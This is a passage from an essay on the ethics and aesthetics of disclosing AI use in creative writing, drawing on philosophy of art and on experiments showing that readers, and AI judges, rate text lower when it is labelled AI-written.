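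Béchard and Kreiman, in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, asked 150 Americans to name their favourite work of art and imagine learning that AI had made it with no human involvement. About 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more. They were predicting their reactions to a work they knew a person had made, and may have overestimated their disappointment. Even taken at face value, their answers suggest that believing AI made a work makes no difference to about a third of people. The playwright can't tell which members of her audience those are, so she has no good reason to treat everyone as if they didn't care.

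The belief probably matters most when a work offers a true account of someone's life. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read stories of lived experience and then learned whether AI had generated them. One person who was told that AI had generated the stories wrote, "I no longer value what I read." Others were told that the stories were not AI-generated, and trusted them more because real parents had written them. Their reaction was partly about evidence, since readers can learn things about a school from a parent's account that they can't learn from an invented one.

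*Dream machine* (2026), a practitioner's guide to creative work with AI, claims that artists lose nothing with their audience by disclosing AI use, because people who reject AI work would have rejected it anyway. But people can reject a work for using AI only if they know it did, so a playwright who doesn't tell them also gets their ticket money.

How much people think they should be told depends on how the writer used the model. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 Americans a short description of a piece of writing and asked whether its writer needed to disclose the use of AI. Some participants imagined themselves as the reader and others as the writer. The pieces included job applications, tutorials and stories. The descriptions also varied in whether the writer could have managed without AI, worked hard, steered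 the model towards a definite goal, and put its text directly into the finished piece.

For people in the reader's position, direct use of the model's text multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 2.6, while deliberate steering cut them by about 70%. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text made a measurable difference, so there was no sign that people expected less openness about entertainment than about a job application. On these results, the playwright's 900 lines are a reason to tell her audience, her detailed outline is a reason not to, and the months she spent on the play hardly matter.

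In Fang and colleagues' study, participants in the writer's position were less inclined than those in the reader's position to think disclosure necessary. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, their odds of saying it was necessary were about 80% lower. When the writer had steered the AI, the gap almost disappeared in the statistical model. That the two groups disagreed most when the writer had directed the work least is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to writers, although the participants were judging imagined cases and had nothing to lose.

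### Secrets that audiences accept

Ghostwriting is the obvious precedent for leaving AI off the cover. J. R. Moehringer ghostwrote Prince Harry's memoir *Spare* (2023), and few adults would have assumed that a prince had written such a book alone. The memories are still Harry's, and they are mostly what buyers want. By contrast, some fans of the YouTuber Zoe Sugg felt cheated when her publisher, Penguin, admitted that she hadn't written her novel *Girl Online* (2014) on her own. Many of them were young and may not have known that celebrities use ghostwriters. The book was also fiction, so it didn't contain a life story that only Sugg could have supplied.

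A convention of not saying who wrote a work is fair only to people who know about it. Readers mostly know that memoirs may be ghostwritten, but audiences don't yet expect plays and novels to be AI-generated. Some writers already act as if audiences expected this. Fang and colleagues cite research by Draxler and colleagues, who found that writers were less likely to acknowledge help from an AI than the same kind of help from a person.

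Pen names cause a different problem for the argument, because they show that a fact can matter to buyers who have no right to know it. Mary Ann Evans published *Adam Bede* (1859) as George Eliot, partly so that critics wouldn't judge it as a woman's novel. A man who refused to read serious fiction by women might have bought it only because he thought a man had written it, but it is hard to see how Evans wronged him. The third premise therefore needs another exception, for secrets that protect someone from unfair treatment or intrusion.

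The playwright might claim this exception too, if she thinks audiences are prejudiced against AI. Even if she is right, her secret differs from Evans's. Evans wrote every sentence of *Adam Bede* and misled readers only about who she was. The playwright's audience would wrongly believe that a person had written most of the lines.

Literary hoaxes go further than pen names when they invent evidence. Laura Albert published fiction as JT LeRoy, supposedly a young man who had survived abuse and prostitution, and another woman played him in public. A pen name alone would have hidden Albert's identity, but the invented life also gave readers a false reason to trust the stories. Someone who publishes an AI-generated novel with a made-up author's photograph and childhood gives readers the same kind of false reason. The playwright doesn't, unless she tells interviewers a made-up story about how she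 thought of a particular speech.

The argument from deception, with an exception for protective secrets, is convincing when a play, novel or poem is sold under one human name but a model generated most of the wording. It has little force against a writer who used AI only for research or corrections. Between those cases, whether the audience is wronged depends on what it takes the name to mean, which may change.

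### Fairness, the audience's values and the cultural record

Some arguments for disclosure concern not only deceived buyers but also human writers, who compete with AI users for the same money. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* quotes Kevin Duffy, founder of the publisher Bluemoose Books, who plans to put an AI-free stamp on his covers and let buyers choose: "let's tell the public what AI is doing." A novelist who takes three years over a book can't compete on price or volume with someone who generates one a week. She depends on readers who prefer human work, and they need to be able to find it.

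But competitors don't normally owe each other an account of their methods. A novelist with a private income has a large advantage over one with a day job, because she can write full time, and nobody expects her to declare it on the cover. The fairness argument also depends on buyers preferring human work, since disclosure won't win human novelists any sales if readers don't care who wrote a book. If buyers do have that preference, hiding a model's role deceives them and also costs a human novelist a sale. Labelling wouldn't address novelists' other complaint, that companies trained models on their books without paying them.

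A broader reason to tell audiences is that it respects their own values. In *I pledge to be transparent about the use of AI*, a science journalist argues that people needn't agree on whether AI writing is helpful or unethical, as long as they agree to be clear about who wrote what. Each person can then act on their own view.

Some of those views don't depend on the quality of the work. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* describes an experiment in which 100 people looked at AI-generated pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half first read a short explanation of how such a system learns from existing images and responds to prompts. Those who read it found the pictures less morally acceptable than the others did, especially when someone made money or gained a reputation from them, but no less attractive. A theatregoer could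 likewise enjoy the play and still object to having paid for it.

But a theatre could not mention everything that somebody in the audience might object to. One person wants to know whether the costumes contain leather, another how the director votes. The case for disclosing AI-generated dialogue is stronger than for most such facts because many people care about it, it concerns what they are paying for, and one sentence is enough to tell them. People with rarer concerns can ask, and the theatre should then answer truthfully.

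Another argument for telling audiences is that it keeps the cultural record accurate. Historians use plays and novels as evidence of how people spoke and what they worried about. If models wrote a large share of the dialogue from the 2020s but it carries human names, future historians could easily misread it. But the record has never been reliable. The 1623 collection of Shakespeare's plays printed *Henry VIII* as his alone, though most scholars now think John Fletcher wrote a good part of it. An accurate record also doesn't require telling the audience. The playwright could leave a full account with a library, and if she registers her copyright in the United States, the Copyright Office will already have a short one. She should write the full account while she still has her prompts and drafts.

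### The case for saying nothing

Writers have long kept their methods private. Nobody expects a novelist to reveal her discarded drafts or her arguments with her editor, and some novelists would find it hard to work if they had to explain themselves as they went. This is a good reason not to demand prompts and chat logs, but a weaker reason to hide that a model generated the dialogue. A novelist can disclose that without describing how she prompted the model, just as a food label lists ingredients without giving the recipe.

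Privacy matters more to people who could suffer for being open. *A seldom-mentioned question*, a discussion of academic writing, points out that researchers who work in a second language may rely heavily on a model, while senior colleagues with language editors can truthfully say they used no AI. If both must declare their AI use, only the first group risks looking less capable. The same could happen to a playwright who drafts in Polish and uses a model to translate the script into English. A rule that exempts AI correction from disclosure would spare some of these writers, but a full machine translation would still count as AI-generated under a definition like Amazon's. A credit such as "written in Polish by" the playwright, with a note on the translation, would inform the audience without suggesting that she hadn't written the play.

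Others say that AI is just a tool, like a typewriter or a rhyming dictionary, and that writers don't list their tools. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, accepts that language models predict text in a way that resembles autocomplete. But Fisher thinks a language model is a genuine candidate for co-authorship because it can produce a whole set of statements on a topic, rather than suggest the next word as autocomplete does.

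Even if the playwright doesn't accept that a model can be a co-author, calling it a tool doesn't settle whether people should know about it. A player piano is a tool, but a recitalist who mimed in front of one would still be cheating the audience. Sahebi and Montefiore make the point with spell-checking software, which people don't ordinarily bother to mention but which would matter a lot at a spelling bee. The need to tell people depends on whether the tool did the thing they admire the person for.

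A few works need to hide who or what made them for a while. In 1943 the Australian poets James McAuley and Harold Stewart put together poems by an imaginary dead poet, Ern Malley, partly from books they had at hand. They sent the poems to a modernist magazine to test whether its editor would think they were good, and he published them. The test would not have worked if they had told him first that Malley was imaginary. A play could similarly wait until its last scene to reveal that a model had generated everything that had made the audience cry.

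This is a reason to delay disclosure, but it doesn't justify never telling the audience, and the delay needn't be long. *What's Behind the Magic?* (2025), a study of live dance, told some spectators about the technology in advance and others only after the performance and a survey. The groups were too small to show much about how the timing affects people (one had only eight spectators), but a theatre could easily copy the procedure. The booking page could warn that something about how the production was made won't be revealed until the end. People who buy a ticket after reading that have agreed to a surprise, much as they do at a magic show, and anyone determined to avoid AI can choose not to go. An editor tricked by a hoax hasn't agreed to be surprised, so Ern Malley's inventors needed a better justification than a theatre would.

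Finally, disclosure might become pointless. If everyone came to assume that plays contain AI-generated dialogue, the playwright's name would no longer mislead them, and the argument from deception would fail. The theatre poll suggests that this hasn't happened yet, so a writer who keeps quiet still benefits from the assumption that the playwright wrote all the dialogue.

Audiences wouldn't learn much about a particular play from a general suspicion of AI, either. One person might imagine that the model had checked the spelling and another that it had written the whole script. The moral philosopher Nicholas Barrow warns that, without clear markers, people will stop assuming that a person made what they read and will come to distrust all of it. That would be hardest on playwrights who had written every line themselves, because they would need some way to prove it. If only AI users had to print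 a notice, its absence would help these playwrights only if audiences trusted AI users to comply.

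## Whether a work's origin is part of its artistic value

The argument from deception assumes only that people care who wrote a work, but they might be wrong to care. If a generated speech is as good as one the playwright could have written, someone who enjoys it less after reading in the programme that it was generated may be confused about what makes a speech good. Critics and philosophers argued about this long before language models, mostly over forged paintings and the private lives of poets.

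In a hypothetical case, a woman whose brother has died writes a fourteen-line poem about his coat. A man who has lost nobody asks a language model for a sad poem about a dead brother's coat, and by coincidence it produces exactly the same text. Are the two poems equally good?

Suppose a man and his sister each present a poem mourning a death, but she wrote hers and he generated his with AI. Someone could prefer the sister's poem without thinking it the better poem. The reason might be moral, since the man would do wrong to pass off the generated lines as his own grief. It might also be historical, since a historian might keep only the sister's poem as evidence of how people mourned. Origin is part of artistic value only if it makes an aesthetic difference, so that the generated poem is worse as a poem.

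A poet who never had a brother could also arrive at these lines by imagining the whole situation. If the generated poem is worse because nobody felt the grief, the poet's version may have the same fault, but it doesn't if the problem is that no person wrote the generated poem.

### The case that origin is irrelevant

In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging the success" of a literary work. They accepted that a poem comes from its author's mind, but thought that knowing the poet's plan doesn't help a critic decide how well the poem works. A successful poem already shows what the poet was trying to do, and if the poem fails, the critic has to search letters or conversations for an intention that the poem doesn't fulfil. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding, which has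 to work whatever the cook intended.

Wimsatt and Beardsley also separated the poet from the speaker, the "I" of the poem. The grief in the fourteen lines belongs to the speaker, and readers can attribute it to the sister only by inferring something about her life. They gave the death of a friend or brother as an example of evidence outside a poem. The generated poem has the same speaker with the same dead brother, so by their standard all three poems are equally good.

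Wimsatt and Beardsley's view still allows some facts about origin to matter. They thought that a word's meaning includes its history, which can include the author's own use of it. If the sister's family had always used "coat" to mean a lie, her poem might have a meaning that the generated one lacks. Wimsatt and Beardsley also assumed that people can infer a designer from the fact that a thing works. Language models make that inference unreliable, because a poem can now work without any poet having planned it. But they never used the inference to judge quality, so their standard still holds.

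Barthes (1967), in *The Death of the Author*, was more concerned with where a text gets its meaning. He objected to critics who explained Baudelaire's poems by Baudelaire's failings, as if every work were its author confiding in the reader. He called a text a "tissue of quotations" from the surrounding culture, and thought these come together in the reader, not the writer. He replaced the author with a "scriptor", who comes into being with the text and has no passions to put into it, only an immense dictionary to draw on.

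Barthes's account of writing sounds remarkably like a description of a language model. But he was describing modern writing in general, including work by people whose brothers have died, so his account gives no reason to rank the sister's poem above the generated one. It doesn't show that they are equally good either, because his subject was interpretation and he offered no standard of quality. He also didn't propose taking names off books. People who buy poetry can feel cheated by a poem about a brother who never existed, but Barthes's reader can't, because that reader is an abstraction "without history, biography, psychology".

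The philosopher Alfred Lessing wrote about fakes, and his main example was Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who forged more than a dozen old masters, partly to humiliate the critics who had rejected him. In 1937 a museum in Rotterdam unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which a leading expert had hailed as Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren confessed only after the war, when the Dutch authorities accused him of selling a national treasure to Hermann Göring.

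In *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), Lessing argued that nothing was aesthetically wrong with Van Meegeren's fake Vermeer. It looked the same after Van Meegeren confessed, so anyone who had found it beautiful had no reason to stop. It lacked originality, because Van Meegeren was imitating in the twentieth century something new that Vermeer had achieved in the seventeenth, but Lessing treated originality as a matter of art history. According to Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*, the writer Arthur Koestler thought that people who prefer an original they can't tell from a copy are confused at best and snobs at worst.

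On Lessing's view, the sister's poem and the generated one are aesthetically equal. They differ little even in historical originality, since both appeared in the same week and neither introduced a new way of writing. If the man signs the generated poem and invents a dead brother, he does something morally wrong, but the lines are no worse for it.

### Identical words, different works

The best-known case for the opposite view is Borges's short story *Pierre Menard, Author of Don Quixote*, in which a French writer composes, without copying, passages that match Cervantes word for word. The narrator judges Menard's text "almost infinitely richer" than the original. He reads Cervantes's description of history as the mother of truth as conventional praise, but finds the same words astonishing from Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James, because he takes them to mean that history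 creates truth instead of investigating it. He also finds Menard's style affected, because Menard is a twentieth-century Frenchman writing the Spanish that came naturally to Cervantes.

But the narrator is a comic figure, and his last suggestion undermines the lesson. He recommends "erroneous attributions" to enliven dull books, such as reading a medieval devotional work as if James Joyce had written it. If a false name can enrich a text as much as a true one, the richness comes from what the reader imagines, and the man could improve the generated poem by lying about it. Borges shows how a belief about the author can change what someone finds in a text, but leaves open whether the belief needs to be true.

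The American philosopher Arthur Danto thought that a work's origin is part of its artistic value. In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace*, Danto (1974) imagined putting paint in a centrifuge and letting it splat against a canvas. By a fluke, the result looks exactly like *The Polish Rider*, a painting usually attributed to Rembrandt. The painting is deep and searching, but Danto held that the splat is neither, because something made that way cannot have a meaning. Nobody could discover this difference by looking. In *Artworld*, Danto (1964) had suggested that people may need a theory of art even to know that they are looking at art.

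One objection to the example was that an expert would eventually find some difference between the two canvases. That objection fails for poems, since two texts with the same words and punctuation have no hidden differences. A better objection is that a language model isn't much like a centrifuge. It learned from people's writing about coats, brothers and funerals, and it produced the fourteen lines because someone asked for a poem on that subject. Only the match with the sister's poem was a coincidence. If Danto's argument does apply, it separates the generated poem from both human ones, because the poet who imagined her brother still meant something by her lines, even though she hadn't lost anyone.

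Kendall Walton gave origin a less direct role in his 1970 article *Categories of Art*. He imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* that stick out from the wall in different ways. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton guesses that people there would see Picasso's picture as a perfectly flat guernica and find it cold, lifeless or restful, not violent and dynamic. Its flatness would be its most striking feature to them, though people used to paintings ignore flatness because it is standard for paintings. What a work is like therefore depends on the category in which people perceive it, and its history helps to determine which category is correct.

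Fifty years later, Walton, in *Aesthetic Properties*, mentioned that a listener might mistake computer-generated music in the style of Brahms for the real thing. He found it unclear how hearing music as composed by Brahms would differ from hearing it as Brahmsian. The experience depends on how a work seems to have been made, for instance hastily or with confidence. Its true origin matters when it changes the category in which the work should be perceived.

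Walton admits that the theory fits literature awkwardly, since people don't exactly see or hear a poem's wit. But a poem can strike readers as subtle or ironic, and they can experience it as an elegy or a nursery rhyme. If both poems about the coat belong to the category of present-day English elegies, they don't differ aesthetically under the theory. That could change if generated verse became a category with its own conventions. If readers came to expect a consoling last line from a model and these fourteen lines ended without one, the ending might seem ordinary in the sister's poem but startling in the generated one.

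Savcic drew a stronger conclusion from Walton's theory in 2025. She criticized computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal's 2017 study of AICAN, an image-making system that Bianchi and colleagues describe as balancing imitation of existing styles against departure from them. According to Savcic, the study rests on the assumption that images count as art if they are appealing, novel and indistinguishable from human work. She argues that people can't evaluate AICAN's images as they evaluate human art, because the images lack the external properties needed to put them in the correct category.

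That seems too strong for the generated poem. Walton thought the correct category depends partly on what the maker intended and which categories the surrounding society recognised. Readers already recognise elegies, and the man asked for something very like one. Savcic's argument is stronger when nobody has decided what kind of work the system should produce.

### Whose achievement it is

Dutton imagines a man marvelling at the pianist's speed on a new recording of Liszt's piano studies. A friend then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the recording. The man loses his enthusiasm, although the sound hasn't changed. Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because the man was admiring what a person could do with ten fingers. He argues that every work of art is partly a performance in which someone solves problems within certain limits, and that a forgery is an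 artistic crime because it misrepresents that achievement.

An artist can misrepresent her achievement without using a false name. A musician does this if she announces an improvisation and plays a piece she prepared earlier, even though every note is hers. Conversely, Dutton thought that some stanzas by Keats could turn out to be Shelley's without anyone having to reappraise them radically. By the same reasoning, George Eliot's pen name was harmless in a way that hiding that a model wrote 900 lines isn't.

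The sister found words for her brother's death from her own knowledge of the language, while the man typed one sentence into a model. The model's result is impressive, but the achievement belongs largely to the people who built the system and wrote the texts it learned from, and it is a different kind of achievement from the sister's. Commenting on a draft of Dutton's paper, Walton remarked that the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because it would be "too easy to be impressive". The same could be said of a competent elegy that a model can produce in seconds.

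This doesn't make the generated poem worthless. Dutton thought it philistine both to dismiss a work just because it is a fake and to care only about its surface. He could imagine listeners learning to admire skilful engineers, provided they knew engineers had done the work.

One could object that the achievement belongs to the poet and adds nothing to the poem. Someone who climbs a mountain deserves more admiration than someone who takes a helicopter, but both see the same view from the top. Dutton's best reply develops an example from the philosopher John Dewey. A person who has enjoyed an object as an ancient carving learns that it is a natural accident. He can still call it jagged or even graceful, but not witty or economical, because those words imply that somebody made choices.

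Critics often use such words about poems. Wimsatt and Beardsley could say that any restraint in the fourteen lines is the speaker's, and the speaker is the same in both poems. That works for "restrained" and "bitter", but less well for "economical" or "well crafted", because the speaker is mourning a brother and needn't be composing a poem. So some praise that is true of the sister's poem would be false of the generated one, or true only of choices other people made. This is an aesthetic difference, but a limited one, because the rhythm and the image of the coat are just as good in both.

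### Whether the poem expresses grief

Hepburn (1999), in *Theories of Art*, describes theories of art as attempts to explain its essence through a single concept, such as expression. In *What Is Art?* (1898), Leo Tolstoy defined art as consciously passing on feelings one has lived through, so that other people catch them. He thought the artist's sincerity mattered most to whether people caught the feelings. A reader might cry over an AI-generated poem, but assuming the model felt no grief, she wouldn't have caught anyone's grief from it, and Tolstoy would have called the poem a counterfeit.

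Tolstoy would have been more willing to accept a poem about losing a brother from a poet who never had one. He counts a boy's story about meeting a wolf as art even if the boy invented the meeting, as long as the boy has known that fear and makes his listeners share it. By the same standard, the poet need only have known loss of some kind.

Tolstoy also expected audiences to notice insincerity and resist it. That looks optimistic, since many readers can't tell generated text from human writing. His theory gave odd results for human art too, leading him to condemn Beethoven's Ninth Symphony.

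The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave a different account of expression in *The Principles of Art* (1938). He argued that an artist starts with a disturbance she can't identify and finds out what she feels by finding the words, rather than starting with a clear emotion and looking for a way to transmit it. The sister might discover in the eleventh line that she is angry with her brother. For Collingwood, setting out to produce a known emotion in other people was craft, and the man who orders a sad poem is doing something similar.

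For both Tolstoy and Collingwood, then, the sister's poem is art and the generated one isn't. Danto noted that if art is expression, whether something is art depends on its relation to an artist, so an expression can look exactly like something that expresses nothing.

Critics of these theories distinguish expressing an emotion from being expressive of it. The philosopher Peter Kivy pointed out that a St Bernard's face looks sad whatever the dog feels. The generated poem is sad in that sense, which may be all that a sad poem needs. Wimsatt and Beardsley also observed that "sincerity" and "authenticity" don't mean the same as "unity" or "subtlety", and many bad poems about dead relatives are sincere. Expression may make the sister's poem a more moving document of her life, but Tolstoy and Collingwood need a further argument to show that it makes the poem better.

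### Whether a prompter's intention can fill the gap

Now suppose the sister had asked the model for the poem instead of writing it herself. She describes the coat and the smell of pipe smoke, rejects eleven drafts and keeps the twelfth, which has the same fourteen lines. This time someone is really grieving, and she means the poem to be about her brother.

Her intention gives the poem a subject, which answers Danto's worry, and a reason to read it as an elegy, which helps with Walton's. Tolstoy might accept that she is passing on her feelings, even though a model produced the words. Collingwood's answer would depend on what happened between the drafts. She was finding out what she felt if rejecting the eighth made her realise that she was angry, but not if she simply waited for one that was sad enough. In the first case, she would also do well on Cao's test of meaningful control.

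Her intention doesn't make finding the words her achievement. Like Gervais's gallery visitor who finds the right painting, she recognised good lines but didn't write them.

In *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) offers a psychological explanation for why audiences may resist giving a prompter more credit than this. She describes expert prompting as a learned skill in which people use the model's output to refine what they mean. But she argues that audiences value a work by reconstructing the human performance that led from an intention to a result. They struggle to do this with AI, and often see the prompter as a curator instead of a creator. This theory is about how people judge, so it can't settle whether they judge correctly. It does suggest that describing the eleven rejected drafts would help readers see what the sister contributed.

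### What each view implies for telling readers

The table returns to the original pair, the poem the sister wrote and the one the model produced for the man.

| View | Difference between the poems | Consequence for telling readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wimsatt and Beardsley | None in how well they succeed | Critics can judge the poem without knowing its origin |
| Barthes | None in where their meaning comes together | Naming a person or a model can't settle what the poem means |
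| Lessing | Historical at most, and moral if someone lies | Origin belongs in the historical record but isn't needed for aesthetic judgement |
| Danto | Aesthetic, if the model's lines have the wrong sort of cause | Readers need to know whether there is anything to interpret |
| Walton | Aesthetic only if the correct categories differ | Readers need to know when origin changes the category |
| Dutton | Aesthetic | Readers need to know what each contributor did |
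| Tolstoy and Collingwood | Aesthetic, because only the sister's poem is art | Readers need to know whether anyone was expressing an emotion |

Even the views that treat a work's origin as irrelevant to its aesthetic value don't justify keeping the origin secret. A publisher who agrees with Wimsatt and Beardsley could have a poetry prize judged blind and still announce how the winner wrote her poem. Buyers may care about that for moral or personal reasons, and deceiving them would still be wrong. But the publisher couldn't consistently say that a reader had misjudged the poem's quality just because they didn't know its origin.

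Walton also thinks people often perceive works correctly without checking their history, and needn't check unless they have a reason for doubt. The spread of generated writing gives them a reason, and a statement of origin would mean they didn't have to check for themselves.

Dutton's view requires the most detail in a credit line. Only the full programme note would correctly represent the playwright's achievement in the play with 900 generated lines.

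The expression theories may imply that writers must disclose too much. If readers must know whether real feeling lies behind a poem, a human poet who writes about grief without having lost anyone should have to admit it too. Readers can reasonably expect that of a memoirist, but a poet or playwright is free to invent a dead brother. It is easier to defend telling readers that a model wrote a poem because they would otherwise admire an achievement that was nobody's.

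## How an AI label changes judgements of quality

When researchers put different labels on the same poem or story, readers usually rate it slightly lower on average if the label says AI wrote it. The size of the drop varies a lot between studies, and in some there is no reliable drop. Lessing would probably have thought the drop unjustified, since he held that people who had admired Van Meegeren's fake Vermeer had no reason to change their minds when the forger confessed.

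### The average penalty for creative writing

The largest body of evidence is the sixteen experiments that Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) published as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. They preregistered each one, recording their plans before collecting the data. All 27,491 participants read a short piece of creative writing labelled as the work of an AI model or a person, then rated it for quality, creativity and enjoyment or, in later experiments, for overall appeal.

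The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research for publishers, gives the effect size as d = 0.24, the same as in the invented example of the play's opening scene, and reports a significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. Readers' tastes differ by far more than this average effect, so the label is a poor guide to what any one person will think.

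In most of the experiments, the supposed human author was described only as "a participant in a prior study". Respect for a famous name therefore can't explain those results, although it might explain the result of Abel and Johnson's experiment, which used Jason Brown's name.

The experiments by Raj and colleagues ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and today's models write much better than the ones they used. That improvement matters less than how people's expectations of AI have changed, because both groups always read the same text. In early 2023 many people had only just heard of ChatGPT, and readers in late 2026 may expect something quite different when they see the label. The penalty didn't fade over the fifteen months of the research, but that is a short period to extrapolate from.

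In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), the same three researchers had reported that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people judged short stories. An effect as small as 0.24 is easy to miss in a single experiment.

### Attempts to reduce the penalty

Raj and colleagues spent most of the series looking for conditions under which the penalty would shrink. The table shows what they varied.

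| What the researchers varied | Participants | Change in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | 1,342; 2,753 | None that held across experiments |
| Poetry or prose; happy, sad or neutral content | 2,755 | None reliable |
| Human characters or animals, aliens and robots | 2,739; 3,510 | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Instructions to judge artistry or objective quality | 3,590 | None |
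| Articles about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities, read beforehand | 1,526 | None |
| A name, a gender and other human traits for the AI | 1,799; 864; 909; 908; 1,280 | Larger in one experiment, unchanged in the other four |
| A person using AI as a tool or collaborator | 1,799; 856; 665; 1,572 | None: about the same as for AI alone |

In one experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty significantly larger, which fitted a theory that people resent machines that seem to intrude on human territory. But the effect didn't appear in two direct repeats, one with even more humanising language, or in a later experiment. Humanising an AI might enlarge the penalty in some circumstances, but one positive result in five is weak evidence that it does.

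The results for collaboration are more consistent. In the last experiment, Raj and colleagues used five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, so AI had presumably played no part in them. They told one group that an AI had written the story, another that a person had, and a third that a person had written it using an AI model. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered the appeal rating by 0.393 points and the collaboration label by 0.390.

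That is discouraging for a playwright who hopes that "with" will lower opinions of her play less than "generated using". But the collaboration label left out how much the AI had done, and readers may have assumed that it did nearly everything. Raj and colleagues didn't test anything like the full note proposed for her programme. In Cheong and colleagues' study, the softer line "with assistance from" AI tools lowered opinions of a news article very little, so the wording or the type of text may matter.

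In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire compared people who worked with an AI with people who worked with another person. Evaluators judged the work about equally good, but thought the AI users had put in less effort and saw them as less competent and less warm. This suggests that a playwright who worked with an AI could get equally good reviews and still lose some of her reputation. McGuire's result may differ from Raj and colleagues' because they compared collaborators with people who worked alone, and readers may give less credit for any shared work.

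### Ratings and willingness to pay

A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that people will pay less. Raj and colleagues tested this in one experiment by offering participants another piece of writing if they gave up a ten-cent bonus. The AI label didn't significantly change how many accepted. This is weak evidence, though, because the label didn't significantly lower appeal ratings in that experiment either, except when the AI had human traits.

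Abel and Johnson provide a better test, because the AI label did lower ratings of the story they used. After reading the first half, participants could give up money or do extra work to read the rest. Those who thought an AI had written the story were as willing to do so, and spent as long reading, as those who thought Brown had written it. This was true even of the 36% of participants who said they valued human writing more.

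People may just have wanted to know how the story ended, whoever had written it. Participants in both experiments also received the offer after they had started reading. A label on a booking page would come earlier and might stop some people from starting at all, an effect neither experiment could detect.

### What happens when the labels are swapped

In most label experiments, people rate one text, but Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked people to choose between two. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, for example as a sonnet, in Cockney or as a dream. They had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in each of the same 30 styles, following a one-line instruction.

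The 556 human participants each saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the true names, and a third saw them swapped, so that GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name and vice versa. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 AI models. The table shows how often each group chose the passage that GPT-4 actually wrote.

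| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI passages. True labels removed that preference, and false labels strengthened it. The shift of 13.7 percentage points corresponds to a Cohen's h of 0.28. Cohen's h measures effect size for percentages and has the same rule of thumb as d, so this is a small effect, roughly in line with the one Raj and colleagues found for ratings.

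The task measured how well a passage imitated a style, not its literary quality, so a clumsy passage could still be the more convincing imitation of Cockney. The labels also named Queneau, a celebrated writer, so his reputation may explain some of the shift in people's choices. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found the same pattern, but they tested only AI judges.

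Labels may matter less when readers can check a text against a rule. One exercise was a lipogram that had to avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times, while the English version of Queneau's passage never used it. When GPT-4's attempt was labelled as Queneau's, 6 of 33 people chose it, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labelled correctly. The groups were too small to show that the false label deterred people, but there was no sign that it attracted them. The AI models chose GPT-4's attempt more often when the labels were swapped, in 64% of cases compared with 29% under the true labels.

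All 13 models showed a larger label effect than people did. In a second study, Haverals and Martin had 14 models judge passages written by each of the 14. The average shift was 25.8 points, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4's prose. The models also had to explain their choices. Some explanations written under true labels praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the human Cockney passage as a sign of commitment, but one written with the labels swapped called the same passage "caricatured". In 5,846 pairs of judgements that differed only in the labels, the models chose a different text about a third of the time.

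Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned this preference from human writing and from the human feedback used to train them. They didn't test that explanation, and newer models may behave differently from those of spring 2025. Still, a magazine that uses a model to sort submissions would be wise to remove any statement about AI use before scoring, just as it might remove writers' names for a human judge.

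### A study that found no reliable penalty

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and gave each participant one of them. A line above the story named the author as either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or Claude, and some participants saw no such line. They excluded people who couldn't recall the label or failed a question about the story, which left 254 participants.

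The story's average score across creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend was 4.72 on a seven-point scale with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant.

This looks like a contradiction of Raj and colleagues, but the study was too small to be one. It had 77 people in the human-label group and 83 in the AI-label group, or about 80 in each. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, using the normal 5% threshold for significance. The smallest effect that two groups of 80 can detect that reliably is:

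d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/80) = 0.44

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the true effect were 0.24, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 270 people in each group.

The 0.20-point gap between the human and AI labels gives a d of about 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45. That range includes both no effect and the 0.24 that Raj and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible. Todasco and Cesare's study is weaker evidence against a small penalty than against a large one, and they say it wasn't designed to detect a small one.

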